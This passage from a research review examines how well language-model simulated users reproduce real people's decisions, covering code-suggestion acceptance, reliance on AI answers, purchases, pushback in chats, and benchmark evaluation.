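None of the studies discussed here compares the same user model with and without a reasoning stage on suggestions that real people accepted or rejected. The evidence for staged prompting as a way to imitate people's choices is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from other tasks.

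Researchers could start with the RealHumanEval log. Besides the versions with and without reasoning suggested earlier, they could include one that describes the code without judging it, to see whether any written text changes the choice or only an evaluation does. Another version could ask what the programmer would notice in two seconds, which is closer to how people read code suggestions shown in grey at the cursor.

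The acceptance rate alone would be a misleading measure of success. Suppose a user model accepts 60% of the suggestions without reasoning and 30% with it. The gap to the programmers' 11% acceptance rate shrinks from 49 points to 19. But if the model's choices are unrelated to the programmers' in both versions, Cohen's kappa is zero both times, and the reasoning stage has only made the model accept fewer suggestions.

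## The decision stage: options, thresholds and repeated samples

The reasoning stage produces a paragraph of text, but the researcher needs a single decision to log. After reading our faulty loop, a simulated programmer might write: "This compares each number with the one before it, which is what the task needs. I'm not certain what happens on the first pass." Whether that becomes an accept or a reject depends on the options the researcher offers, the rule for choosing between them, the answer format, and how the researcher handles answers that don't fit it.

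### From text to a log entry

The simplest method is to search the model's reply for the word "accept". This fails on replies like "I'd accept this if the first comparison were fixed", which is closer to a rejection. A safer method makes the model answer in JSON, a standard format for labelled data, and allows only tokens that can lead to one of the listed options.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a model to choose from a fixed set of answers. Ten open-weight models generated 32 million responses to political surveys in place of real respondents. Restricting the answer to the listed options generally matched individual respondents best. Adding a reasoning field before the answer made the match slightly worse on the three voting surveys and slightly better on the fourth survey, on social change.

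A restricted format guarantees a valid answer, but a model that would have asked a question must pick an option instead. Without the restriction, some replies fit no option. Suppose 100 runs produce 50 accepts, 30 rejects and 20 unreadable replies. The acceptance rate is 62.5% if the researcher drops the unreadable replies and 50% if they count as rejections. Dropping them is harmless if they are random formatting errors, but not if they are mostly hesitations. Researchers should log unreadable replies as a separate category so that readers can calculate the rate both ways.

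### Lenient and strict rules

An acceptance rule sets how sure the simulated user must be. If a correct suggestion saves g seconds, a wrong one costs l seconds, and p is the probability that it is correct, accepting pays off on average when p × g > (1 − p) × l, or

p > l / (g + l)

With the earlier figures of 20 seconds saved and 60 lost, the threshold is 0.75.

Suppose that, after the paragraph about the loop, the user model assigns about a 70% probability to the code being right. Ellis and colleagues' rule favors accepting anything useful in which the model finds no bug, so the model will probably accept the code. If the rule were instead to reject whenever it is unsure, the same reasoning should lead it to reject the code.

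The decision rule can change which assistant has more of its suggestions accepted. Suppose half of assistant A's suggestions are 95% likely to be right and the other half 30% likely, while all of assistant B's are 70% likely. A user with a threshold of 50% accepts half of A's suggestions and all of B's, while a user with a threshold of 90% accepts half of A's and none of B's.

If a simulated user accepts too much, making the rule stricter until the overall rate looks right may lower acceptance in the wrong cases. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulated customers failed to lose interest in the particular cases where the real customer did, rather than being too agreeable across the board.

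### A strict user on a simulated phone

Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PARE, the simulated phone mentioned earlier, in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*. An assistant on the phone watches what the user does and offers help unprompted. In one scenario, an email arrives about the user's budget for renting a flat. The user sees only a shortened notification, but the assistant reads the whole email, checks the user's saved flats, and proposes removing the ones that are now too expensive. It changes nothing unless the user accepts.

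The simulated user has to move around the phone as a person would, opening an app before reading what is in it. On each turn it writes a thought in plain text and then one action in JSON, so the reasoning and the decision are two steps in a single reply. The actions on offer depend on the current screen. Accept and reject appear among them only while a proposal is waiting, which prevents the model from accepting something nobody has offered. (The system prompt describes both actions as "always available", but the model also gets the current list on every turn, so this probably does little harm.)

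The prompt contains the sentence "You have to be EXTREMELY STRICT about accepting proposals" twice. It tells the model to reject a proposal that misunderstands the user's goal, is vague, or needs an app the phone doesn't have, and to reject when in doubt. Even so, GPT-5-mini as the simulated user accepted 78.2% of the proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the assistant with the highest acceptance rate. "Extremely strict" doesn't correspond to any particular threshold, so a researcher has to run the simulation to find out how strict the simulated user is.

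The simulated user could also leave a proposal waiting and keep using the phone, a third response that the prompt doesn't list as a way to answer a proposal. Nathani and colleagues call this gathering context. The table shows how the user first responded to proposals from four of the seven assistants. The last column is calculated from the numbers in their paper.

| Assistant | Accepted | Rejected | Gathered context | Simulation ended first | Accepted, as a share of immediate answers |
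|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% | 2.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 64.1% | 7.4% | 23.4% | 5.1% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9% | 15.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.0% | 6.4% | 74.7% | 2.8% | 71% |

Gemma's overall acceptance rate was only 17.6%, mostly because the simulated user left its proposals unanswered. The user rejected Gemma's proposals outright less often than any other assistant's. Each simulation stops after ten turns, and 79.5% of the Gemma proposals that led the user to gather context were still unanswered at that point. These count against the acceptance rate just as rejections do.

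Nathani and colleagues take a high rate of gathering context as a sign that the assistant spoke too early, for example by offering to schedule a meeting before the user had opened the email about it. That fits some cases, but a user who ignores a useless proposal and carries on would also be counted as gathering context. Oddly, the simulated user rarely rejected proposals, even though it was instructed to do so when unsure. A longer time limit would show how many of these proposals the user eventually accepts. Forcing an immediate choice would make the results simpler, but they would no longer show whether a proposal was bad or just badly timed.

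### Changing the user model

Nathani and colleagues then ran 50 of their 143 scenarios with three user models, four times each. A scenario counts as a success if the user's goal is met by the end.

| Assistant | Accepted, GPT-5-mini as user | Accepted, Claude as user | Accepted, Qwen as user | Success, GPT-5-mini as user | Success, Claude as user | Success, Qwen as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
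| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 77.0% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 32.9% | 74.6% | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% | 23.9% | 76.4% | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

With the same prompt, acceptance of Claude's proposals fell from 79.8% to 49.5% when Claude replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulated user. So the acceptance threshold depends on the user model as well as on the written rule.

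Nathani and colleagues report that the assistants rank in the same order with all three user models. This is nearly true for acceptance. Claude always comes first and GPT-5 second, but Gemini and Qwen swap the last two places when Qwen is the user. That swap is well within the margin of error, but so is almost every other difference between assistants with Qwen as the user. The gap between the first and last assistants is 26 points with Claude as the user and 5 with Qwen, so a team couldn't use these simulations to estimate how much better one assistant is than another.

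The claim doesn't hold for success. When GPT-5-mini simulates the user, Gemini ranks third, ten points behind Claude. When Qwen simulates the user, Gemini ranks first, eight points ahead. Both gaps are about three standard errors.

They also see no sign that a model favors its own proposals, because Claude ranks first whichever model simulates the user. But Claude could rank first every time and still favor its own proposals. Its lead over GPT-5 is 15 points when Claude simulates the user, compared with 9 and 3 points for the other two user models. The larger lead could come from a mild preference for its own style, or from a stricter user widening the gaps between assistants.

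People checked that the scenarios made sense, but none took part as users. Nathani and colleagues defend GPT-5-mini as the default simulated user because it separates the assistants well. That is useful in a benchmark, but it isn't evidence that people would accept about 80% of Claude's proposals.

### Measuring a probability

A single choice reveals little about a user model that could have chosen either option. Researchers usually want the probability that it accepts, which they can estimate directly by running the same case many times. If the true probability is 0.65, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 2.4 points with 400.

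A method that takes less compute is to label the options A and B, read the model's probabilities for those two tokens, and divide the probability of the label that means accept by the sum of both probabilities.

Many models favor one label or position regardless of which option it holds, so the researcher should ask again with the options swapped. Suppose the probability of accepting is 0.80 when accepting is option A and 0.50 when it is option B. The average is 0.65, and the order effect is the difference, 0.30. A researcher who always listed accepting first would report 0.80, which is 15 percentage points above the average.

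This order effect might not cancel out in a comparison of two assistants. A suggestion with an obvious bug might get 0.04 in one order and 0.02 in the other, because order matters little when the answer is clear. An assistant with many borderline suggestions would therefore gain more from listing "accept" first.

After a reasoning stage, label probabilities apply only to the paragraph the model has just written, so the researcher has to average them over many sampled paragraphs to get the overall probability.

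Ahnert and colleagues advise against reading token probabilities for simulated surveys. They changed the order of the options and replaced the options' full text with letters, then checked whether the answers stayed the same. For the largest models, agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance) was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with restricted answers. Averaging over both orders should remove some of this instability. Wang and Hu average this way in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), where reversing the order moved acceptance by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model. But *GYROval* (2026) points out that the makers of commercial models rarely provide token probabilities. Without them, researchers can run half the samples in each order.

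### How large order effects are

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges pick the better of two summaries of an article, then swapped their order and asked again. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judge picked the same position both times and therefore a different summary. The judges tended to favor the summary next to the article. The summaries were similar in length and content, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judges chose by position when they detected little difference in quality.

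These disagreements fell by 44% to 65% when judges could answer "equal" and reflected on separate criteria before choosing. Part of that reduction comes from judges answering "equal" in both orders, which counts as consistent. An "unsure" option for a simulated user could have a similar effect, and the researcher would then have to decide, as in PARE, how to count an unsure user.

Better models do not reliably avoid position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, much weaker ones in leading models, and almost none in models that reason at length before answering. But in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), where models chose between two possible improvements to something, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice in nearly half of the decisive pairs when the options swapped places, while GPT-5.6 Terra hardly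 ever did. Position may matter more for those questions because they have no correct answer. Deciding whether to accept a borderline suggestion is similar, so it is worth testing each user model on the actual task.

Reversing the order of the options doesn't remove a model's preference for a particular word. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". A researcher can check for this by sometimes asking "Do you dismiss this suggestion?", so that "yes" means reject.

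### Repeated samples are not a population

Running a user model more times on the same prompt gives a more precise estimate of what that model does with that prompt, but no information about how people differ. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of accepting any suggestion, and a researcher treats each of 1,000 runs as a different programmer. Over 20 suggestions, nearly all of these "programmers" will accept between 6 and 14. If half of a real group accepted everything and half accepted nothing, the acceptance rate would also be 50%, but nobody would accept close to 10.

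The runs also usually vary too little. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) points out that a model almost certain of one answer keeps giving it, even at temperature 1. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs of GPT-5.2 at the same temperature varied 72% as much as people did, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

Personas supply some of the missing variation, but they can exaggerate the differences between groups and understate those within them. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in a European survey and compared the answers to 15 questions. The facts in a persona explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, leaving 81% for everything else about them. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between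 runs was 12% as large as that remaining 81%. The facts in the personas also accounted for about 2.4 times as much variation in the model's answers as in people's. If the same happens with code, simulated beginners will differ too much from simulated experts and too little from each other.

### AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to build human disagreement into a simulator. The simulator was meant to be a cheap substitute for people who pick the better of two model answers, a choice that developers then use as training feedback. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But it was far too consistent, differing from the majority of its own repeated choices 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

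Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt and the examples in it, which raised the figure to 26%. For training, they also reversed a random quarter of the choices, which raised it to 43%.

When developers train a model for too long on human feedback, its score keeps rising but people start to like its answers less. This also happened with the noisy annotators, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. A ranking of training methods and existing models based on simulated feedback correlated at 0.98 with the ranking based on human feedback. The correlation was 0.94 when the ranking included only the methods that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves.

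However, the more realistic simulator's feedback was less useful for training. People preferred answers from a model trained on its noisy feedback to those of a reference model 43% of the time, about the same as before the training (44%). The rate was 50% after training on feedback from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% after training on human feedback.

Random reversals would work badly for accepting and rejecting code. If the user model accepts with probability p and the researcher reverses a quarter of its choices, the acceptance rate becomes

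0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

Acceptance rates of 8% and 6% would become 29% and 28%. The order stays the same, but the gap halves and both rates are far too high. The reversals are also independent of each other, so they can't simulate a programmer who stays wary all afternoon after one bad suggestion.

Asking the model to randomise doesn't work either. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to give an answer with a stated probability, and most gave it either almost always or almost never. A researcher who wants a simulated user to accept 11% of the time has to draw the random numbers with ordinary code.

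Later work has also cast doubt on varying the prompts. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave models 1,144 personas each and found that their answers clustered in a few places near the human average, leaving out more unusual people. Its analysis suggests that adding more personas wouldn't help. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), simulated people who each made one choice mostly chose the same option, usually the one that seemed most rational. Asking the model once how a whole population would divide gave more varied results. Similarly, Ahnert and colleagues best matched the spread of survey answers when they had models state a probability for every option. A researcher could ask a model what share of programmers would accept a suggestion, then draw individual choices from the answer. That may give a more accurate acceptance rate, but each draw is independent, so it doesn't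 simulate a programmer who chooses consistently over a session.

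## How closely simulated choices match real ones

The most direct test of a simulated user is to put it in a situation that real people have faced and compare their choices. Ellis and colleagues couldn't do this in their study with 18 programmers because the simulated and real programmers worked with different assistants. Three studies from 2026 come closer, covering decisions about whether to rely on an AI system's answer, buy something, or dispute what an assistant has written. None of the three used prompts with a reasoning stage, so they test simulated users in general but can't show whether staging helps.

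### Relying on an AI's answer

In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with an AI agent. The player sees a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the beginning of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". The player can rely on the answer, which wins points if right and loses points if wrong, or choose to look it up later, which scores zero. The points don't affect anyone's pay.

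In one experiment, 50 people played with five agents, which answered questions on college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. Whether people relied on an answer depended much more on its wording than on its subject. Averaged over the five subjects, they relied on 87% of the answers that began by expressing certainty, 54% of those that began with moderate confidence ("I think it's...") and 9% of those that began by expressing doubt. With moderate wording, reliance ranged from 50% for law to 60% for algebra.

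In October 2026, Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to language models. Their main test used four open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered A or B to choose between relying and looking up, and they averaged the probability of relying over both orders of the options. They compared the results with the 15 published human rates, one for each combination of subject and wording.

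For example, with moderate wording, people relied on the algebra agent 59.8% of the time and the philosophy agent 52.7%. Mistral Small relied on them 27.8% and 45.1% of the time, so its level errors are 32.0 and 7.6 points. People relied on the algebra agent 7.1 points more than the philosophy agent, while Mistral Small relied on it 17.3 points less, so the effect error is 24.4 points. The table shows the average level error over all 15 rates and the average effect error over all 30 such pairs of subjects. The last column covers only the eight pairs for which the human difference was clearly not zero.

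| Prediction | Level error | Effect error | Right direction, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 | 4 |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 | 5 |
| Qwen 32B | 35.5 | 20.0 | 5 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.5 | 9.1 | 7 |
| Same human average for every subject | 3.2 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Repeating the human study (expected) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.9 |

The best model's effect error is more than twice what we would expect from repeating the study with new people. It is also nearly twice the error from assuming that the subject makes no difference, so none of the four models is a useful guide to which subjects people over-rely on.

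The models also underestimated the much larger effect of wording. Changing the wording from doubt to certainty raised reliance by 77 points among people and 32 points for Mistral Small. Mistral Small's 15 reliance rates still had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human rates, but almost any predictor that accounts for wording would correlate highly. Predicting each rate from just the average human rate for its wording gives 0.94.

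Qwen 7B got seven of the eight clear differences in the right direction despite having the worst level error. This is weak evidence that its ranking matches the real one, because all eight differences are between mathematics or algebra and one of the other three subjects. A model could get all eight right just by simulating more trust in computers for mathematics. When Wang and Hu tried all 120 arrangements of the five subject labels, 12 did at least as well as Qwen 7B.

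In a separate test, four smaller models had to answer with either RELY or LOOK_UP. The smallest, Qwen 0.5B, chose to look up the answer every time. It had the highest level error, at 50.1 points, but the lowest effect error, at 4.6, because always making the same choice amounts to predicting no effect. For Phi 3.5 mini, another of the four, adding personas cut the level error from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the effect error from 10.3 to 17.2.

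In the human study, the law agent answered only law questions, so the effect of an agent's specialty can't be separated from the effect of the questions it answered. Wang and Hu therefore showed their models every question with each of the five specialties. When the wording was confident, Mistral Small relied on the agent 13.3 points more often if the agent's specialty matched the question. People might well do the same, but nobody has run this version of the study with people.

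The comparison also can't test whether simulated choices match those of individual people, because the individual human choices aren't public. The expected error from a repeat study is calculated as if each person's choices were independent of each other. Wang and Hu also had to guess which wording went with which question. Their models saw each question in a new conversation, whereas people played many rounds and adjusted to the agent. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people relied on the same moderately confident phrases about five points less when the agent usually sounded certain.

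The study also used models from 2024, none of which was among the strongest even then. Newer models might do better, especially if they could reason before giving a one-word or one-letter answer, but the study provides no evidence either way.

### Deciding whether to buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, from June 2026, uses decisions about real money, whereas the people in that game had nothing to lose. A Chinese matchmaking service uses a language model to sell its services to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. The study covers 2,790 of these conversations, 793 of which ended in a payment.

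At three points in a conversation, a user model received the parent's profile and everything written so far, and wrote the parent's next message. The real and simulated parents were therefore replying to the same history. Another language model judged whether each reply showed the parent resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated stage minus the real one. If the real parent writes "Busy" (resisting) and the simulated one asks "How much?" (considering), the bias is 3 − 0 = 3.

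Across 374 conversations, the average bias was +0.09 for parents who eventually paid and +0.40 for those who didn't. The table shows the share of replies at two of the stages.

| Stage | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated non-buyers were at the deciding stage in 4.3% of replies, as often as the real non-buyers, and didn't make up purchases. They mostly showed interest where real parents had dismissed the agent.

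The average bias for simulated buyers is low because positive and negative errors cancel out, although the study concludes that simulators reproduce buyers almost exactly. Simulated buyers were considering the purchase 13 points too often. Their bias was +0.20 and +0.28 at the first two points in the conversation and −0.20 at the last, when real buyers were close to paying. For non-buyers, the bias rose from +0.25 to +0.43 to +0.50.

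To reduce the bias, a second prompt told the user model that real parents can be cold, impatient or evasive, and that it shouldn't feign interest out of politeness. This brought the average bias over all parents from +0.24 to −0.04. But the gap in bias between non-buyers and buyers hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, with the bias now at +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. The study interprets this to mean that the prompt made the model lose interest, but not in the right cases.

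That conclusion relies on a standard that even a perfect simulator could fail to meet. Suppose that half of all parents with identical histories reply "Busy" and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and later pay. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time, for an average stage of 1.5. That is 1.5 too high for the non-buyers and 1.5 too low for the buyers, so the gap would be 3.

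Some gap is therefore unavoidable unless the simulator knows the outcome in advance. Under the second prompt, the simulator is biased a little high for non-buyers and a little low for buyers, as we would expect from a simulator whose overall level is about right. The study doesn't estimate how much of the gap is unavoidable, but researchers could do so by training a model on the real conversations to predict the next stage from the history, then measuring that model's gap.

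The firmer result is that simulated users showed far too much interest overall under the first prompt. This fits with other researchers' finding that simulated customers on tau-bench were over-cooperative. A second user model, from DeepSeek, had nearly the same biases, and the gap also remained when a DeepSeek model replaced the original judge.

The study also contains a rough test of effect match. After the agent asked a neutral question, 3.5% of real parents and 4.7% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%, which is 42 percentage points higher for real parents and 71 points higher for simulated ones. The agent chose when to pitch, so the pitches weren't randomised, but both groups were reacting to the same ones. A sales agent trained on the simulated parents would probably pitch too much.

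Neither prompt had a reasoning stage, and both told the model to output only the parent's reply. A judge inferred the parents' decisions from their messages, and there were no human labels to check those inferences against. Chinese matchmaking also has its own customs, such as using a polite "no need" as a firm refusal, so these results may be a poor guide to how much simulated users overstate interest in other settings.

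### Disputing what the assistant says

The third comparison uses WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, were the first to test simulated users on it this way. They showed nine models the first message and the chatbot's answer, and asked for the user's next message or a sign that the user would have ended the conversation. They tried 50 prompts, 13 of which told the model to reason step by step. The prompt that best matched real messages overall simply told the model to reply as a human, without asking for step-by-step reasoning.

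The simulated users kept the conversation going 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, and were worse than chance at predicting which users would leave. Twelve people who tried the same task were better at predicting who would leave and at matching sentence structure, but their messages were no closer to the original user's in vocabulary, content or style than the models' were. Guessing what a particular stranger will write next is hard for anyone, so a poor match to individual users doesn't prove that a simulator is bad.

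In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) adapted one of these prompts in November to test for an effect match. He selected conversations in which the user stated a position and the assistant then clearly challenged or endorsed it. A language model labelled the next message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position. The user models had no reasoning stage and wrote only the next message or a marker for no reply.

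The table shows how often real and simulated users pushed back when they replied. The real users and the main user model, GPT-6 Luna, replied in the same 1,777 conversations. The Claude models were tested on only about 200 conversations.

| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 points |
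| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

Luna pushed back as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. The other four pushed back more when the assistant disagreed, though the samples for the Claude models are too small to say which of them came closest to real users. Sonnet and Opus pushed back far more often than real users did in both situations, but the difference between their two rates was more realistic than Luna's.

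Luna's apparent indifference depends partly on the definition of pushback. After a challenge, 21% of its messages were claims that the assistant had misunderstood, such as "I meant...", compared with 6% of real users' messages. The main analysis doesn't count these as pushback, but Huang had a language model examine 40 of them, and in about half the user was insisting on the same point. Counting half of these messages as pushback would make Luna's difference about 5 points smaller than real users', instead of 12, and counting all of them would make it slightly larger than theirs.

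A better explanation of Luna's behaviour is that it checks facts. Another set of labels recorded whether the assistant's position was correct.

| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's position, incorrectly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

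Real users reacted mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. In the last row, where the user has made a false claim and the assistant has accepted it, Luna objects to the claim more than half the time, even while playing that user. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it fails.

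This looks like the problem of simulated pupils and searchers who know too much. It would also affect a simulated programmer who wrote a faulty line of code and then saw the assistant build on it. The real programmer would probably be pleased with the suggestion, but the simulated one might reject it because of a bug it was supposed to have missed. Sol reacted the same way as Luna, pushing back after 26% of correct challenges and 62% of incorrect ones.

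The first of Huang's two remedies was to show Luna three real replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna then pushed back after 24.0% of challenges and 23.5% of endorsements, so its overall rate of pushback was slightly more realistic, but the difference between the two was still almost zero. Three randomly chosen replies worked about as well. The examples seem to have taught Luna how often people object, but not how the assistant's stance affects whether they do.

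The second remedy was to tell Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This raised the difference between challenges and endorsements to about 12 points, compared with 10 for real users in the same conversations. Luna objected less when the assistant endorsed a false claim (41% of the time, down from 57%), but it disputed incorrect challenges almost as much as before (52%, down from 54%). Since the prompt told Luna what to react to, the improvement may show only that it can follow instructions. Researchers would also need to know how people react before they could write such a prompt.

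Language models supplied all the labels for stance, pushback and correctness. Sol, which judged pushback, was also one of the simulated users and comes from the same company as Luna. It found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public set. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, also found that Luna's difference was smaller than real users', but a third, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found practically no gap between Luna and real users in 100 conversations. Two judges agreed only moderately on which of the assistant's positions were correct (kappa 0.52). The result would be much more reliable if people labeled a few hundred of these messages.

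The conversations weren't randomised either, and challenges may come up on different topics from endorsements. Huang also chose very clear challenges. In a random sample of 50, real users pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time.

### Annotators are not users

An older result looks much better than any of these. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to accept or reject offers of help from an assistant that watches someone's computer activity. On 120 test cases, the model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 91.67% of the time. Its F1 score was 91.80%. This score combines the share of the model's acceptances that were right with the share of the annotators' acceptances that it reproduced.

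Its prompt has a reasoning stage of a kind, since the model writes a thought before its judgement in the same reply. Lu and colleagues didn't test a version without the thought.

The results imply that the test cases were divided equally among four situations: the assistant offered help that the user accepted, offered unneeded help, rightly stayed silent, or stayed silent when help was needed. Half the correct answers were therefore "accept", so the agreement isn't due to one answer being much more common, and kappa is about 0.83. Without the extra training, GPT-4o accepted every unneeded offer and agreed with the annotators only 51% of the time.

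But the test is narrow. In half the cases the assistant made no offer, and the model was judging its silence. The rejected offers all came when the user needed no help, for example when they had just switched to a program and done nothing. None of the four situations includes an offer of the wrong help to a user who needs some. Deciding whether to accept such an offer is harder, and it is the decision users usually face with code.

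The 91.67% also measures agreement with annotators who read about someone else's activity, a task closer to an LLM judge's than to a user's. Annotators have been asked to consider the offer, so it doesn't interrupt them. They also don't know the user's plan as the user does, won't have to fix the result if the help is bad, and haven't already dismissed several offers that day.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional developers for five days as they did their normal work with an assistant that offered, unprompted, to improve their code. The developers opened 52% of the offers that appeared just after they had committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). When the offer followed an AI edit they had just turned down, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers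 felt "like advertisement".

Developers can open an offer without accepting the code in it, and Kuo and colleagues didn't randomise the timing, so the offers may also have differed in quality. Still, developers in an earlier round of interviews said they often turned suggestions down because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. An annotator who sees only a log and a sensible suggestion has little chance of predicting those refusals. Training a model on annotators' decisions can make it agree with annotators, but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether it agrees with users.

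### Why a better level can come with a worse effect

In all three of the 2026 comparisons, a simulated user's level error was a poor guide to its effect error. A little algebra explains why. Let b_1 be the simulator's level error in one situation and b_2 its error in another. The simulated difference between the two situations is then the real difference plus

b_1 − b_2

The effect is the difference between two situations, so an error that is the same in both cancels out, however large it is. In Huang's study, Sonnet pushed back 29 points too often after challenges and 24 points too often after endorsements, so its effect was off by only 5 points. Luna's errors were smaller, at 7 and 19 points, but they differed more, so its effect was off by 12.

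The same reasoning applies to attempts to correct a simulated user. Giving Luna examples of real replies moved its rates closer to people's in both situations but didn't change the effect. Personas improved Phi's level in the trivia game by different amounts for different subjects, which made its effects less accurate. Telling the simulated parents they could lose interest corrected their average level, but the study didn't test whether it also corrected their exaggerated reaction to a sales pitch, which would have been more useful for deciding how often to pitch.

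A much larger study of survey experiments found the same problem. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models imitate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The researchers measured how far each simulated answer was from the real person's answer, and how far the simulated effect of each message was from the real effect. Across countries, the correlation between the two errors was only 0.10.

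They also chose among prompts the way a researcher without experimental results would have to, by checking which one best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. The prompt that did this best included answers from similar people, but it made the simulated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that had the model reason through a psychological theory of how values and beliefs lead to action made the effects more accurate in eight of nine, although the model's individual answers did not consistently get closer to people's.

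This is some of the best evidence that written reasoning can bring simulated effects closer to real ones, but the reasoning also made one model's simulated people far more consistent than real people. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among the real participants. In the model's answers, it rose from 0.39 without the reasoning to 0.75 with it, presumably because the prompt told the model that beliefs lead to action.

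A team testing coding assistants therefore can't assume that a simulated user who matches real users' acceptance rate for one existing assistant will respond correctly to a new one. Data from a single assistant reveal only b_1. To see whether the error changes, the team needs real users' choices under at least two versions that differ in the way it plans to test. Lin and colleagues go further and recommend treating simulated experiments as observational studies by default, because changing the assistant may also change the person the model is playing.

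## How well simulations reproduce evaluation results

A simulated user can write many unrealistic replies and still produce an accurate evaluation of an assistant. For example, a simulated customer who is too polite may end up with the same refund as a rude one. Someone choosing an assistant mainly needs to know whether the simulation accurately measures how often the assistant completes its task and how highly its users rate it.

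Three studies have compared evaluation results from real and simulated users, and the studies seem to disagree. SimulatorArena presents simulated users as a practical alternative to human evaluation, while *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) calls them unreliable.

### A benchmark with a simulated customer

Two of the three studies use tau-bench, the benchmark mentioned earlier, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024). The assistant has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing database records. The simulated customer gets its goal from an instruction that the assistant never sees. The customer sees the conversation but not what the assistant does in the database.

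In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instruction also says that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". To pass, the assistant must correctly return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and include the numbers 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. How pleasant the conversation is doesn't affect the result.

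Checking the final database is easy and objective, but it only works if each task has one correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task with GPT-4 Turbo as the assistant and reworded the instruction until they found no ambiguity, so the simulated customers are clearer about what they want than real customers usually are.

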